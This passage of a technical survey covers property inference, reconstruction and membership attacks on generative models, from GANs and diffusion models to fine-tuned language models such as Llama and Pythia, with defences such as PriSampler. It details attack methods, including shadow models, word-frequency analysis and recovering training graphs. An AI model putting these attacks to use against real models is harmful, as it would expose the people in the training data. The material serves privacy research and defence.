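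The number of faces an attacker needs to draw depends on the attack. Estimating a proportion with a typical sampling error of one percentage point takes 2,500 faces, however many photographs the company used. Reconstruction needs counts with errors well below √n records, where n is the number of training photographs. If the attacker draws m faces, the sampling error is up to 0.5n/√m records, which equals √n when m is n/4 and falls to a twentieth of √n when m is 100n. At 100 faces per photograph, the attacker would need a million faces for 10,000 photographs, with an error of up to 5 records, and 100 million faces for a million photographs, with an error of up to 50 records.

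### A generator that has learned only the population

Dinur and Nissim's bound can also be applied to a GAN that generalises perfectly. The calculation here is not taken from a published paper. It assumes that the company's photographs are a random sample from a population, that the share of generated faces meeting any condition exactly equals the population's share, and that the attacker draws an unlimited number of faces and labels them without error.

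Suppose that a condition has population share p. The generator's answer is np. The true count in the dataset differs from np only by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(np(1 − p)), which is at most ½√n

For 10,000 photographs, the standard deviation is at most 50 records. Over the 1.8 million queries of the linear-programming attack, the largest gap would be about five standard deviations, or 250 records. The generator's error is therefore on the order of √n, the level at which Dinur and Nissim's guarantee of reconstruction no longer holds.

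No one had to add noise to reach that level. The generator would give the same answers whichever 10,000 people the company had photographed, so the answers reveal nothing about who they were. Dwork and colleagues describe a curator who similarly publishes a known population average instead of the dataset's own. The published figure typically misses the dataset's average by about 1/√n, but no attacker can use it to tell whether a particular person is included, because it does not depend on the dataset.

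A generator can answer counting queries with errors well below √n only if it reproduces chance features of its training set. Suppose that half the population are men, but 5,060 of the 10,000 training photographs happen to show men. A generator that produces 50.6% men rather than 50% has fitted the sample rather than the population. Fitting the sample on this condition alone reveals the dataset's composition more precisely than knowledge of the population would, but it doesn't expose any individual. Reconstruction is possible only if the generator fits the sample on a very large number of different conditions.

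A company cannot train a generator that has learned only the population, because it does not know the population's shares. Its best estimate of the share of men usually comes from its own photographs, so a well-trained generator is likely to come close to their 50.6%. Dwork and colleagues make the same point about their curator, who would already need to know the population average. A real generator probably fits the sample on broad conditions that its discriminators check closely, and departs from it on finer ones.

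An error of about √n also does not prove that a generator is safe. Suppose a generator has memorised a random half of the 10,000 photographs and produces only copies of those. Its share of men typically differs from the full dataset's by half a percentage point, or 50 records, just as the population-only generator's does, yet it exposes 5,000 people completely. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* uses the similar example of a curator who answers from a random half of the database to show that preventing reconstruction does not mean preserving privacy. The size of a generator's errors on counting queries therefore cannot be used to tell whether it has generalised or copied.

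### What reconstruction would still need

Dinur and Nissim's attacker knows who is in the database and enough about each person to work out which of them a query covers. An outsider with a face generator has no list of the people in the photographs, so even with very accurate counts, the outsider cannot write down the equations to solve.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* describes a variant in which the attacker needs less prior knowledge. The attacker starts with a public list of candidates, and the secret bit for each is whether that person is in the dataset. An outsider with photographs of 20,000 candidates could test every condition on each photograph to get the attributes that the attack assumes are known. The outsider would then try to recover the list of people the company photographed.

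The outsider would also need about n sufficiently varied queries, and familiar facial attributes overlap too much to supply them. Almost everyone with a beard is a man, so a count of bearded men adds very little to a count of beards. Dwork and colleagues give an exact test for variety, known as partial discrepancy. For any two candidate databases that disagree about at least, say, a tenth of the people, the test uses the largest difference between their counts on any single query. If that difference is more than 2E for every such pair, an attacker with enough computing time can rule out all candidates with that many mistakes. If it is less than 2E for some pair, the curator can publish answers that fit both. An outsider could invent thousands of arbitrary conditions, for example by running neural networks with random parameters on the faces, but there is no reason to expect the generator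 to be accurate on conditions far from those its discriminators check.

The third requirement is a bound on the error for all, or at least most, of the queries. Training is meant to make the largest error over the discriminators small, but the outsider does not know how small it became. The requirement also gets stricter as the dataset grows, because √n becomes a smaller fraction of n. For a million photographs, √n is 1,000, or 0.1% of the dataset, and the theorem does not apply if the generator consistently makes a larger error.

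An estimate of the share of men needs none of this, only one reasonably accurate answer.

### Privacy bounds for GAN samples

Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, asked how much protection a GAN gives individuals when its owner adds no noise in training and releases only samples. They use a weaker form of differential privacy that allows a small extra term δ:

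Pr[K(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[K(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Here K trains a GAN on n records and releases m samples, and x and x′ differ in one record. (Lin and colleagues use m for the training records and n for the samples.) Their first theorem gives a guarantee in which, once the generator's own errors are negligible,

δ ≈ (m/n) · 2ΔΓ / (ε(1 − exp(−ε)))

Δ is the largest absolute value that any discriminator can output. Γ measures how complicated a combination of discriminators must be to express the difference between two generators.

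The proof starts from the fact that one person can change a count by at most 1. Changing one record therefore moves the average of any discriminator function over the dataset by at most 2Δ/n. Each generator's average for every discriminator is close to that of its own dataset, so two generators trained on neighbouring datasets also have averages close to each other. Lin and colleagues use this to limit how well one sample can distinguish the two generators. Each further sample adds the same amount to that limit, so δ grows in proportion to m.

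With Δ = Γ = 1 and ε = 1, δ is about 3.2·m/n. For n = 10,000 photographs and m = 1,000 generated faces, δ is about 0.32. Beyond about 3,200 faces, δ exceeds 1 and the guarantee has no content, because no probability can be larger than 1.

Even with a small δ of this kind, the guarantee is weak. Suppose the company published m of its real photographs, chosen at random. Replacing one person's photograph would affect the release only if the company chose that photograph, which has probability m/n. Publishing raw records therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = m/n, the same rate as the GAN. A useful guarantee needs δ to be far smaller than 1/n. The theorem gives an upper bound on the leak, so it does not show that a GAN leaks as much as raw records would. But Lin and colleagues also prove that, for a single sample and ε of order 1/n, no guarantee can have a δ that shrinks faster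 than 1/n.

Negligible error is a very strong assumption, because δ shrinks in proportion to 1/n only if the generator's mismatch with its dataset is small compared with the effect of changing one record. In Dinur and Nissim's terms, E must be less than one record on every yes-or-no condition in F, compared with a √n of 100. The GAN in this theorem therefore fits even the chance features of its training set almost perfectly. If its discriminators covered enough varied conditions, an attacker with the right background knowledge could reconstruct the data from it. The attack would take many more than n samples, and the bound on δ would pass 1 long before then.

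The second theorem concerns membership inference and holds even if the attacker can draw unlimited samples. The attacker receives one image, either from the training set or fresh from the population, and has to tell which. One common measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the attacker gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so that guessing scores ½. Lin and colleagues prove that

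AUC ≤ ½ + r − r²/2

where r is the total variation distance between the generator's output and the population, the largest difference in probability that the two give to any event. For a GAN with negligible approximation and optimisation error, their bound on r shrinks as n^(−1/4). The abstract gives this rate for the AUC itself, but it applies to the excess over ½. The rate is slow, since 16 times as many photographs only halve the bound on r. If r were 0.1, the AUC could be at most 0.595.

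This result assumes that the probability that training produces a particular generator falls exponentially with that generator's total loss on the training records. Lin and colleagues consider this assumption unlikely to hold strictly in practice. If it holds, then given the finished generator, a training record has exactly the same distribution as a generated sample. So if 30% of the generator's faces are men, the expected share of men in the training set, given that generator, is also 30%. The simplest property inference attack is then right on average, while membership inference gets harder as n grows.

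If a model's owner trains it with differential privacy, the guarantee covers the model's parameters and anything generated from them. Later work has found that releasing samples alone can leak less than releasing the parameters. *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (2025) proves this for linear regression when the owner releases only a few samples. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (2026) shows, also in a simple model, that the advantage can remain even with infinitely many samples, but neither result covers face generators.

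### Private synthetic data

A curator can also build differential privacy into the production of synthetic records. Blum, Ligett and Roth (2013), in *A Learning Theory Approach to Noninteractive Database Privacy*, a result they first published in 2008, prove that this is possible for enormous numbers of queries if computing time is no object. For any set of counting queries chosen in advance, their algorithm produces a synthetic database that answers all of them approximately. If each record has b bits and there are Q queries, the error as a share is roughly

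(b · log Q / n)^(1/3)

leaving out constants, smaller logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε. Adding separate noise to each answer does much worse on long lists of queries, because under the basic method the noise has to grow in proportion to Q. Here the error grows only with the logarithm of Q. The algorithm chooses at random among possible synthetic databases and gives exponentially more weight to those that answer the queries well.

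For a million people with 20 yes-or-no attributes each, and a million queries, the formula gives an error of about 7 percentage points, or 70,000 records. This is far more than √n, which is 1,000, so there is no conflict with Dinur and Nissim. In general, the error in records grows at least as fast as n^(2/3), which is always above √n. With later algorithms the error grows more slowly with n, but they allow a small δ.

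The general guarantee is useless for photographs. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image at 24 bits per pixel has 98,304 bits, and with 10,000 such images the formula gives an error above 100% even for two queries. For data with continuous values, Blum and colleagues prove that no differentially private synthetic database can guarantee useful answers even to queries that count the values in a given interval. Bousquet and colleagues later showed that a private generator can match the data on a set of discriminators if and only if a private algorithm can learn that set from examples and output one of its members.

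Private synthetic data that answers counting queries accurately reveals the composition of the original dataset. If "male" is one of the queries, the share of men in the synthetic records must be close to the share in the original records.

Blum, Ligett and Roth's algorithm takes time exponential in b. In *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data*, Ullman and Vadhan (2020) prove that if one-way functions exist, no efficient differentially private algorithm can produce synthetic records that approximately preserve even all the two-way marginals of every database. A two-way marginal is the share of records with a given pair of values in a given pair of columns, such as "male" and "wears glasses". One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. In the worst case, an efficient algorithm that does preserve the marginals has to include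 one of the original rows in its output.

The proof uses a database in which each row is a message with a valid digital signature, encoded so that simple conditions on a few columns check the signature. If synthetic data preserves the fraction of rows that satisfy each condition, it must contain a row from which an attacker can decode a valid signed message. Producing a new signed message would require forging a signature, which is infeasible, so the algorithm must have copied the message from the original data.

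Photographs of faces do not contain digital signatures, so Ullman and Vadhan's theorem does not imply that an accurate face generator has to copy its training data. The difficulty also comes from requiring artificial records, since a curator can privately and efficiently publish all the two-way marginals as a list of numbers with noise added to each. But the theorem does rule out a guarantee that an efficient generator can match even the two-way marginals of every dataset and still protect each record.

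## Composition inferred from image and table generators

None of these theorems predicts how far the share of men in an actual generator's output will be from the share in its training set. Zhou and colleagues measured this difference in their 2021 attacks on GANs. They chose the composition of each training set, trained a GAN on it, and tried to recover the composition from the GAN's output.

### Counting random samples

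The first attack, the simplest kind of property inference, labels random samples and counts them. The researchers tried it on five tasks. In each, they trained the property classifier and the GAN on different records from the same dataset.

| What the attacker estimates | Dataset | Type of GAN | Training records | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men | CelebA, photographs of celebrities | WGAN-GP | 40,000 | Over 95% |
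| Share of men | AFAD, photographs of Asian faces | PGGAN | 10,800 | Over 95% |
| Share aged 18–20, the rest being 30–39 | AFAD | PGGAN | 10,800 | About 80% |
| Share of 0s among handwritten 0s and 1s | MNIST | DCGAN | 3,000 | Over 98% |
| Share earning over $50,000 a year | US census records | TGAN | 4,200 | Over 86% |

The first three types of GAN generate images, and TGAN generates rows of a table. For each task the researchers trained 40 target models, eight at each of five true shares (30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%).

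With 20,000 random samples from each model, the estimates missed the true composition by an average of 2.4 percentage points for sex on CelebA, 2.9 for income and 9.7 for age. An attacker who ignored the model and always guessed 50% would miss by an average of 12 points across true shares of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The attacks on sex and income therefore reveal a lot about the composition, while the attack on age is only slightly better than guessing 50%.

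Chance explains very little of these errors. With 20,000 draws, the standard error of a share is about 0.35 percentage points, so drawing more samples would hardly help. Most of the error must come from a consistent bias in the classifier or the generator.

An 80% accurate classifier can produce a large bias. If it labels 80% of each age group correctly, a generator whose faces are 30% young yields

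0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.38

The attacker estimates a true share of 30% as 38%, 40% as 44%, 60% as 56% and 70% as 62%. Only the estimate for 50% is correct. The average error over the five shares is 4.8 points, about half the error Zhou and colleagues found for age. The table repeats the calculation for the other two tasks, assuming accuracies of exactly 95% and 86% and equal error rates in both groups.

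| Task | Always guessing 50% | Expected from classifier errors alone | Measured with 20,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, CelebA | 12 points | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Income, census | 12 points | 3.4 points | 2.9 points |
| Age, AFAD | 12 points | 4.8 points | 9.7 points |

Classifier errors alone could account for the whole error in the income estimates, but they leave about 5 points unexplained for age. The generator may have caused some of that remainder, but the classifier may also have been less accurate on generated faces than on real ones, or on one age group than on the other. Unequal error rates shift the estimates in one direction. On both face datasets, the estimates of the sex ratio were least accurate when 70% of the training photographs showed men, and the researchers suggest that their classifier mistook men for women more often than women for men.

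Adding samples reduces the error most when there are few of them. The researchers repeated the attack with between 4 and 65,536 samples. For the AFAD models trained on equal numbers of men and women, the average error fell from 17.8 points with 4 samples to 3.7 with 1,024. Even for a perfectly balanced generator, an estimate from four samples would be off by 18.75 points on average, so the error at that size is almost entirely due to chance. With 1,024 samples, chance accounts for only about 1.2 points.

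### Correcting for the classifier

An attacker who knows the classifier's error rates can apply the usual correction to the age reading of 0.38 and get (0.38 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.30. The correction removes a bias of 8 percentage points and raises the sampling error only from 0.35 to about 0.6 points.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested this correction on StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on celebrity faces. They paid people to label about 9,000 generated faces by hand, which put the share of women at 64.2%. A classifier that recognised 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men reported only 61.0%. The correction gives

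(0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 0.638

which is within half a point of the hand count. A weaker classifier, which recognised 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men, reported 53.2%, and the correction raised that to 63.6%. The error rates came from real photographs, but Teo and colleagues found that they were close enough to the rates on generated faces.

The attacker needs to know the classifier's error rates on faces like those in the training set. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had no data resembling the training set and used a ready-made sex classifier trained on a different collection. The training set, drawn from AFAD, was 30% men, but the attack inferred 59%. The same classifier labelled 56% of the training photographs as men, so it accounted for 26 points of the 29-point error and the generator for only 3. A second ready-made classifier worked well on both face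 datasets.

Even a perfect correction recovers an attribute's share of the generator's output, not its share of the training set. Teo and colleagues compared StyleGAN2 and a second GAN with their shared training set on several attributes and found that both GANs' output was less skewed. An auditor who relied on the output would have underestimated the imbalance in the training set.

### Choosing the latent codes

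Zhou and colleagues designed a method that needs fewer samples, for attackers who pay for each one or fear that thousands of requests will attract attention. The attacker must be able to choose the latent codes. The attacker first trains 100 shadow models, 20 at each of the five shares, and feeds the same 100 latent codes to all of them. For each shadow model, the attacker compares the share of positive labels with the model's known composition, then adjusts the codes to reduce the gaps. After many rounds, the attacker feeds the codes to the target model and counts the positive labels.

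Besides being more efficient than random sampling, the method can compensate for a biased classifier, because the attacker adjusts the codes until the labels match the true composition of the shadow models' training data.

The results were nevertheless weaker. The average error was 9.8 points for sex on CelebA, 10.1 for age, 4.5 for income, 7.2 for sex on AFAD and 4.9 for the handwritten digits. A hundred random draws are off by about 4 points on average through chance alone, so on CelebA the optimised codes were probably worse than random ones. The researchers' own comparison supports this, since with fewer than about 150 samples, optimised codes usually beat random ones in the other four tasks but not on CelebA. Raising the number of codes to 200 increased the CelebA error to 12.6 points, which is worse than always guessing 50%.

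Codes adjusted on one set of networks may not work on another, and the researchers suggest that some shadow datasets were too different from the targets' data. But the shadow models did not have to match the target exactly. Codes adjusted on PGGANs trained on a different face collection still gave estimates close to the truth for WGAN-GP models trained on CelebA.

Estimating a share outside the range of the shadow models is a harder test of the attack. The researchers trained 21 target models at a share of 20%, while the shadow models covered only 30% to 70%. The attack's estimate was within 2 percentage points for 8 of the 21 models, so it can extrapolate, but it missed by more than that for the other 13.

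### From composition to membership

An estimate of the composition can also help with membership inference. Zhou and colleagues started from an attack that measures how closely the generator can match a given photograph, compares that with a shadow model's best match, and classifies the photograph as a member if the difference passes a threshold. They made the threshold easier to pass for photographs of people of the majority sex. On GANs trained on 2,048 CelebA photographs, 30% of which showed men, this raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.61. The improvement persisted when the inferred share of men was wrong, as long as it was clearly below 50%.

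The gain may provide little information about any individual photograph. If half of the non-members were men, an attacker who guessed "member" for every woman and "non-member" for every man would reach an AUC of 0.60 without checking how closely the generator's output matched any photograph. The attacker can infer from the composition that a woman is more likely than a man to be in the set, but cannot use it to distinguish one woman from another.

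Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, tried the idea on image classifiers. They argue that the fixed adjustment amounts to choosing a different threshold in that setting, so they trained a network to set the size of the adjustment from the classifier's output. In their main example, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 66.9%. Composition helped much more with attribute inference. An attack on a hidden attribute had done no better than guessing, but it reached 89% accuracy once the attacker knew the attribute's share in the training data and balanced their own data accordingly.

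### Diffusion models

Later attacks on generators mostly kept the counting but dropped both the shadow models and the optimised latent codes. By 2023, diffusion models had replaced GANs in much image generation. To train one, the owner adds noise to real images in small steps and trains a network to remove it. To generate an image, a program called a sampler starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove it step by step.

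*PriSampler* (Hu and Pang, 2023) was the first study of property inference against these models. The attacker sees only generated samples and does not know which model or sampler produced them. Hu and Pang first trained TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables, on census, bank and medical records. Each synthetic row has a column for the person's sex, so the attacker can count rows without needing a classifier. For 12 properties with true shares between 6% and 70%, the attacker's estimates were off by 0.11 to 1.69 percentage points.

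An error of only a fraction of a percentage point can still be serious for a small group. The census data divide people into five racial categories. The largest rose from 85.3% of the real records to 88.2% of the synthetic ones, while the smallest fell from 0.83% to 0.45%. An auditor who counted the synthetic rows would have underestimated the smallest group's share by nearly half.

These experiments also do not show that the model leaked anything an outsider could not have known. The training records were part of each public dataset, so someone who knew the share of men in the whole dataset could have guessed the share in the training set to within sampling error. The experiments on faces are more informative because Hu and Pang set the shares themselves. They trained 20 models of four types on CelebA photographs with 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% men. The average error was between 1.0 and 3.9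 points, depending on the model type, and the largest error was 6.8 points. Always guessing 30%, the middle of the range, would again miss by 12 points on average.

The estimates stabilized after about 500 samples. At a true share of 30%, the standard error with 500 samples is 2 percentage points, so more samples help little when the model's own bias is of similar size.

That bias depends partly on the sampler. One model was trained on a dataset that was 30% men. A sampler that injects fresh noise at each step produced 28.0% men, and a faster one without fresh noise produced 25.0% from the same model. The owner can therefore change the apparent composition without retraining the model, and an attacker who doesn't know the sampler cannot easily correct for the bias.

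Hu and Pang also attacked ten snapshots of one model from different stages of training. Their estimates became more accurate as the images improved, as one would expect if the attack depends on how well the generator matches its data. An owner therefore usually cannot improve the model without revealing the composition more exactly.

The table converts the average errors into records, for comparison with the √n of Dinur and Nissim's theorem.

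| Model and property | n | Average error | Error in records | √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPSDE (diffusion), sex | 1,000 | 1.0 points | 10 | 32 |
| DDPM (diffusion), sex | 1,000 | 3.2 points | 32 | 32 |
| TGAN, income | 4,200 | 2.9 points | 122 | 65 |
| PGGAN, age | 10,800 | 9.7 points | 1,048 | 104 |
| WGAN-GP, sex | 40,000 | 2.4 points | 960 | 200 |
| SMLD (diffusion), sex | 50,000 | 2.8 points | 1,420 | 224 |
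| VESDE (diffusion), sex | 50,000 | 3.9 points | 1,940 | 224 |

For the four largest training sets, the error is several times √n or more, so answers this inaccurate would not support Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction. They still reveal the composition to within a few percentage points, except for age. Only VPSDE has an error clearly below √n, but it was trained on only 1,000 photographs, and the error is for a single question.

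The share of a group in a text-to-image model's output depends on the prompt, which further complicates inference about the training data. Teo and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo with the face of a person", and 54.8% of the images showed women. When they replaced "a person" with "an individual", the share fell to 18.6%. An attacker cannot use either figure to estimate the share of women in the training data without knowing how people in images with those captions differ from the other people in the data.

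### A sampler that hides the share

The owner of a face generator could hide the share of men in the training data by discarding surplus images until the output is balanced. If 10% of the generated images show men, the owner has to discard 80% of them. Balancing two independent properties, each present in 10% of the images, requires discarding 96%. Training on balanced data does not reliably produce balanced output either. One model that Hu and Pang trained on 50% men produced 46.4% men.

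Their own defence, also called PriSampler, intervenes halfway through generation:

1. The owner generates a batch of images, keeps a copy of each one from an intermediate, still noisy step, and labels the finished images as male or female.
2. The owner finds the flat boundary (a hyperplane) that best separates the noisy copies that became men from those that became women.
3. For each new image, the sampler pauses at the same step and pushes the noisy image towards one side of the boundary or the other, in equal numbers. It then finishes removing the noise.

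The push changes the noisy image x to x′ = x + αh, where h is the direction at right angles to the boundary and α is positive for men and negative for women. For tables, the sampler makes the change at the last step.

The defence worked against the counting attack, which inferred a share of men that was on average within 0.8 points of 50%, whatever the true share. But it reduced image quality, which Hu and Pang measure with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). The FID compares the overall statistics of real and generated images, and is lower for better models. For a model trained on 30% men, it rose from about 25 to 40 with one sampler and from 23 to 44 with the other. When they tried to hide sex and age together, the inferred share of young people was 57.4% in one test, against a true share of 79.4%, because the two properties are hard to separate in an image.

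For table generators, the inferred shares after balancing were exactly 50%, and the synthetic data usually remained almost as useful for training. Hu and Pang measured this usefulness by training a classifier on the synthetic rows and scoring it on real ones, from 0 to 100%. Balancing sex in the census data lowered the score only from 79.6% to 79.2%, but balancing age in the bank data lowered it from 75.8% to 69.3%.

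This score does not account for how the defended census table misrepresents the population's racial make-up. By design, the table has 20% of its rows in each of the five racial categories, including one to which less than 1% of the real people belong.

Hu and Pang argue that the defence would hold even if the attacker knew about it, but they did not test such an attacker. They are right about the count itself, since a share that is always 50% carries no information. But if the sampler changes the sex column and leaves occupation and marital status alone, an attacker with similar data could train a classifier to predict sex from those columns, then estimate the true share by counting its predictions. In Zhou and colleagues' census experiment, a similar classifier was accurate enough to estimate the share of high earners to within 3 percentage points.

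Few defences against property inference exist for generators. *QuanText* notes that most such defences protect classifiers, and *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety in diffusion models, gives PriSampler as the countermeasure.

### Properties that only a few records have

Counting generated samples that have a property works poorly when the property is rare. If one car model appears in 0.05% of a collection of photographs, even a perfect generator would produce it only about five times in 10,000 images, and a classifier would probably mislabel more than five other cars as that model. In *Property Existence Inference against Generative Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore give the attacker the easier task of inferring whether the training set contains any record with the property. A car maker might ask this about its own cars, or a person about photographs of themselves.

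The attack resembles membership inference, but the attacker can use other pictures of the same car or person instead of a copy of the suspected training image. The attacker compares each picture with thousands of generated images and adds up the similarity of the closest matches. The comparison uses a neural network that places images with the same property close together, and a correction lowers the score of generated images that resemble almost everything. The attacker guesses that the property was present in the training data if the total exceeds a threshold. They set this threshold by training shadow models with and without such properties.

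Wang and colleagues tested six generators on each of three datasets and compared their method with counting.

| Dataset | Property | AUC, similarity | AUC, counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCars | Model of car | 0.95–0.97 | 0.66–0.87 |
| ImageNet | Type of object | 0.81–0.98 | 0.67–0.82 |
| CelebA-HQ | Identity of a person | 0.62–0.64 | 0.53–0.59 |

The car results are striking because each car model made up at most 50 of the 50,000 photographs (0.1%). A count with an error of √n, about 224, could not distinguish 50 photographs from zero. The attack succeeds without a count because a generator that reproduces a particular car's distinctive shape has probably learned it from pictures of that car, even if there were only a few.

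The attack was much less successful on faces. With a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of absent people, it detected between 2% and 4% of those present. The researchers point out that human faces resemble one another more than cars or types of object do, and that they had only three photographs of each person. With more photographs, the AUC rose above 0.74.

More training data gave little protection. When Wang and colleagues increased the training set from 5,000 to 30,000 faces, the AUC for diffusion models fell from 0.69 to 0.64, and for other types of generator it hardly changed. A larger training set usually weakens membership inference more than this, but a person's features can influence a generator even if it never memorises a photograph of them.

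The researchers also tried to detect the styles of 100 artists in the training data of Stable Diffusion. They hid a large part of each painting, asked the model to fill it in, and measured how well the result matched the original. The AUC was 0.75, but the test was probably too easy. They could not search the billions of training images for each artist, so they counted an artist as present if the model could already imitate the style on request. For absent styles, they used ordinary photographs that a program had made to look like oil paintings. An artist whose work was in the training data but whose style the model could not imitate would not have been among the 100.

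### Graphs and model weights

In *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended the counting attack to generators of graphs, which are networks of linked points that can represent molecules or groups of friends. Their attacker estimates the average number of links per point in the training graphs by calculating the same average for the generated graphs. As with tables, this requires no classifier. On one dataset of social networks with a true average of 5.27, the error was 0.005 for one model and 0.25 for another. Across six datasets and three models, the error never exceeded about 13% of the true value.

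The researchers also used the same samples to recover individual training graphs, not just averages. They paired each generated graph with the generated graph most like it and kept only the links the two shared, on the theory that a model that has memorised a graph will produce several near copies of it. In the best case, this recovered 22% of the training graphs exactly. Here an attacker could learn both the general make-up of the dataset and a good part of its contents from one set of outputs.

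All these attacks use only a model's output. Hu and Pang left open whether an attacker could also infer composition from a diffusion model's weights. Some evidence comes from research on LoRA, which adapts a large model by training a small set of additional weights. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) adapted 3,900 copies of Stable Diffusion to CelebA photographs and trained other networks to predict facts about the photographs from the additional weights alone. *W2T* (2026) also recovers some facial attributes surprisingly well from such weights, without access to any image when it makes its prediction. Both predict labels for the data behind each small adaptation, which is easier than estimating what share of a large training set were men. To estimate that share, an attacker would probably have to train shadow models at many different shares, as Zhou and colleagues did for their latent codes.

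## Composition inferred from language models and tokenizers

Counting is harder to interpret for language models because they are usually pretrained on a huge collection of general text and then fine-tuned on a smaller, specialised dataset. If a hospital fine-tunes a public model on its conversations with patients, an attacker who counts the women in the output may be measuring the share of women among those patients, the share in the general text, or a mixture of the two.

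### Counting patients in generated dialogues

Huang and colleagues tested this on ChatDoctor, a public collection of patients' questions and doctors' answers. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each patient's sex and kept the 29,791 dialogues where the sex was clear. They set aside about half of these as the attacker's data and drew nine training sets of 6,500 dialogues from the rest, three each with 30%, 50% and 70% female patients. They then fine-tuned three public models (Llama-1, Llama-3 and Pythia) on each set.

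They also fine-tuned each model in two ways. A language model reads and writes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training raises the probability f that it gives to the correct next token. In whole-dialogue mode, the model learns to predict every token t of the conversation, so training maximises

Σ log f(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

In answer-only mode, the model reads the patient's question x but learns to predict only the tokens y of the doctor's answer:

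Σ log f(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The difference matters because patients mostly reveal their sex in the question, for example by mentioning a pregnancy.

For the counting attack, the researchers had each model generate 2,000 continuations of each of three openings, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question". They then had GPT-4o label the patient's sex in each text, discarded unclear cases and averaged the results. They also tried a second attack based on word frequencies and shadow models. The table gives the average error of both attacks in percentage points.

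| Base model | Whole dialogue, counting | Whole dialogue, word frequency | Answer only, counting | Answer only, word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |
| Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Always guessing 50% | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

In whole-dialogue mode, counting is about as accurate as the best attacks on image generators. Llama-3's error of 1.1 points is about 70 of the 6,500 dialogues, slightly below √n, which is 81. The attack also needs few generated texts. With 500, the error for Llama-3 was already below 2 points, and random sampling alone would produce an average error of about 1.7 points.

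Asking the model directly for the percentage of women in its training data does not work. Llama-1's answers were off by about 15 percentage points in one mode and 16 in the other, a larger error than guessing 50% would give.

### Errors that an attacker can predict

In answer-only mode, counting is worse than guessing 50% for all three models. Huang and colleagues suspect that the output mostly reflects pretraining, since this fine-tuning never teaches the model to write a patient's question. Before fine-tuning on the dialogues, 64.2% of the patients that Llama-1 generated were women. After answer-only training, the figure was about 66.5% for training sets with 30% women and about 65.5% for sets with 50% women. The attack was accurate to within 1.5 points when the true share was 70%, but only because the model generates close to 70% women anyway.

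An attacker may be able to correct an error as regular as this. Suppose that a model trained on a share r of women generates a share

g = 0.60 + 0.10·r

Training sets with 30%, 50% and 70% women then give outputs with 63%, 65% and 67% women, respectively. An attacker who takes the output shares as the training shares is wrong by 33, 15 and 3 points, much like the real attack on Llama-1. But an attacker who has trained shadow models at known shares can work out both constants and recover the first share exactly, as (0.63 − 0.60)/0.10 = 0.30.

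The correction divides by 0.10, which multiplies every random error by ten. With 6,000 generated texts, the sampling error in g is about 0.6 points, which becomes 6 points in r. With 300,000 texts, the error in r falls to less than 1 point. But generating more texts does not remove the random differences between training runs, which for Llama-1 were large enough to hide any trend between 30% and 50%. The attacker therefore needs something in the output that varies more reliably with the composition than the count of women does.

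The second attack looks for it in the model's vocabulary:

1. The attacker fine-tunes five or six shadow models at each of seven shares, from 20% to 80% women, using the target's base model and training mode.
2. The attacker generates about 100,000 texts per prompt from each shadow model and records what proportion contain each word.
3. A selection program picks the words whose frequency tracks the share of women most closely, and a second program learns to predict the share from those frequencies.
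4. The attacker measures the same words in the target's output and reads off the prediction.

In whole-dialogue mode, the words selected for Llama-1 are obvious ones such as "his", "her" and "female". Their frequencies correlate with the share of women at about 0.95 in absolute value. In answer-only mode, the selected words include "spotting", "scanty" and "ovaries", with correlations of about 0.8. Some words selected for the other models have no clear connection with sex. As the share of women rises, "football" appears less often in Pythia's output and "squats" appears less often in Llama-3's.

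Using word frequencies roughly halved the error for Llama-1 and Pythia in answer-only mode, and cut it by about 40% for Llama-3. Even so, the attack on Pythia only matched a constant guess of 50%. In answer-only mode, the attack also depends on knowing the base model. With shadow models built from Llama-3 instead of Llama-1, the error for Llama-1 at true shares of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 points to 20, the same as always guessing 50%. In whole-dialogue mode, using the wrong base model made little difference.

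A later experiment shows more clearly how misleading a raw count can be. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, which mainly proposes a defence, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 on medical calculation problems. The attacker tried to infer the share of problems that involved a particular formula for kidney function. The true share was 3%, 5% or 7%. In answer-only mode, the counting attack was wrong by 20.8 percentage points on average, so about a quarter of the generated problems must have involved the formula. Using word frequencies reduced the error to 0.85 points. Always guessing 5% would give an error of 1.3 points, so the attacker still gained only a little over knowing the usual share. The researchers also repeated the tests on Llama-1 and got results similar to the original ones, with errors of 18.1 points for counting and 10.0 for word frequencies.

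An owner who measured only the counting error of 20.8 points would wrongly conclude that the model was safe. Similarly, in Dinur and Nissim's example, an answer with a huge variance still reveals Anna's bit by being odd or even. A large error hides the composition only if the attacker cannot predict the error and nothing else in the output varies with the composition.

### Diagnoses

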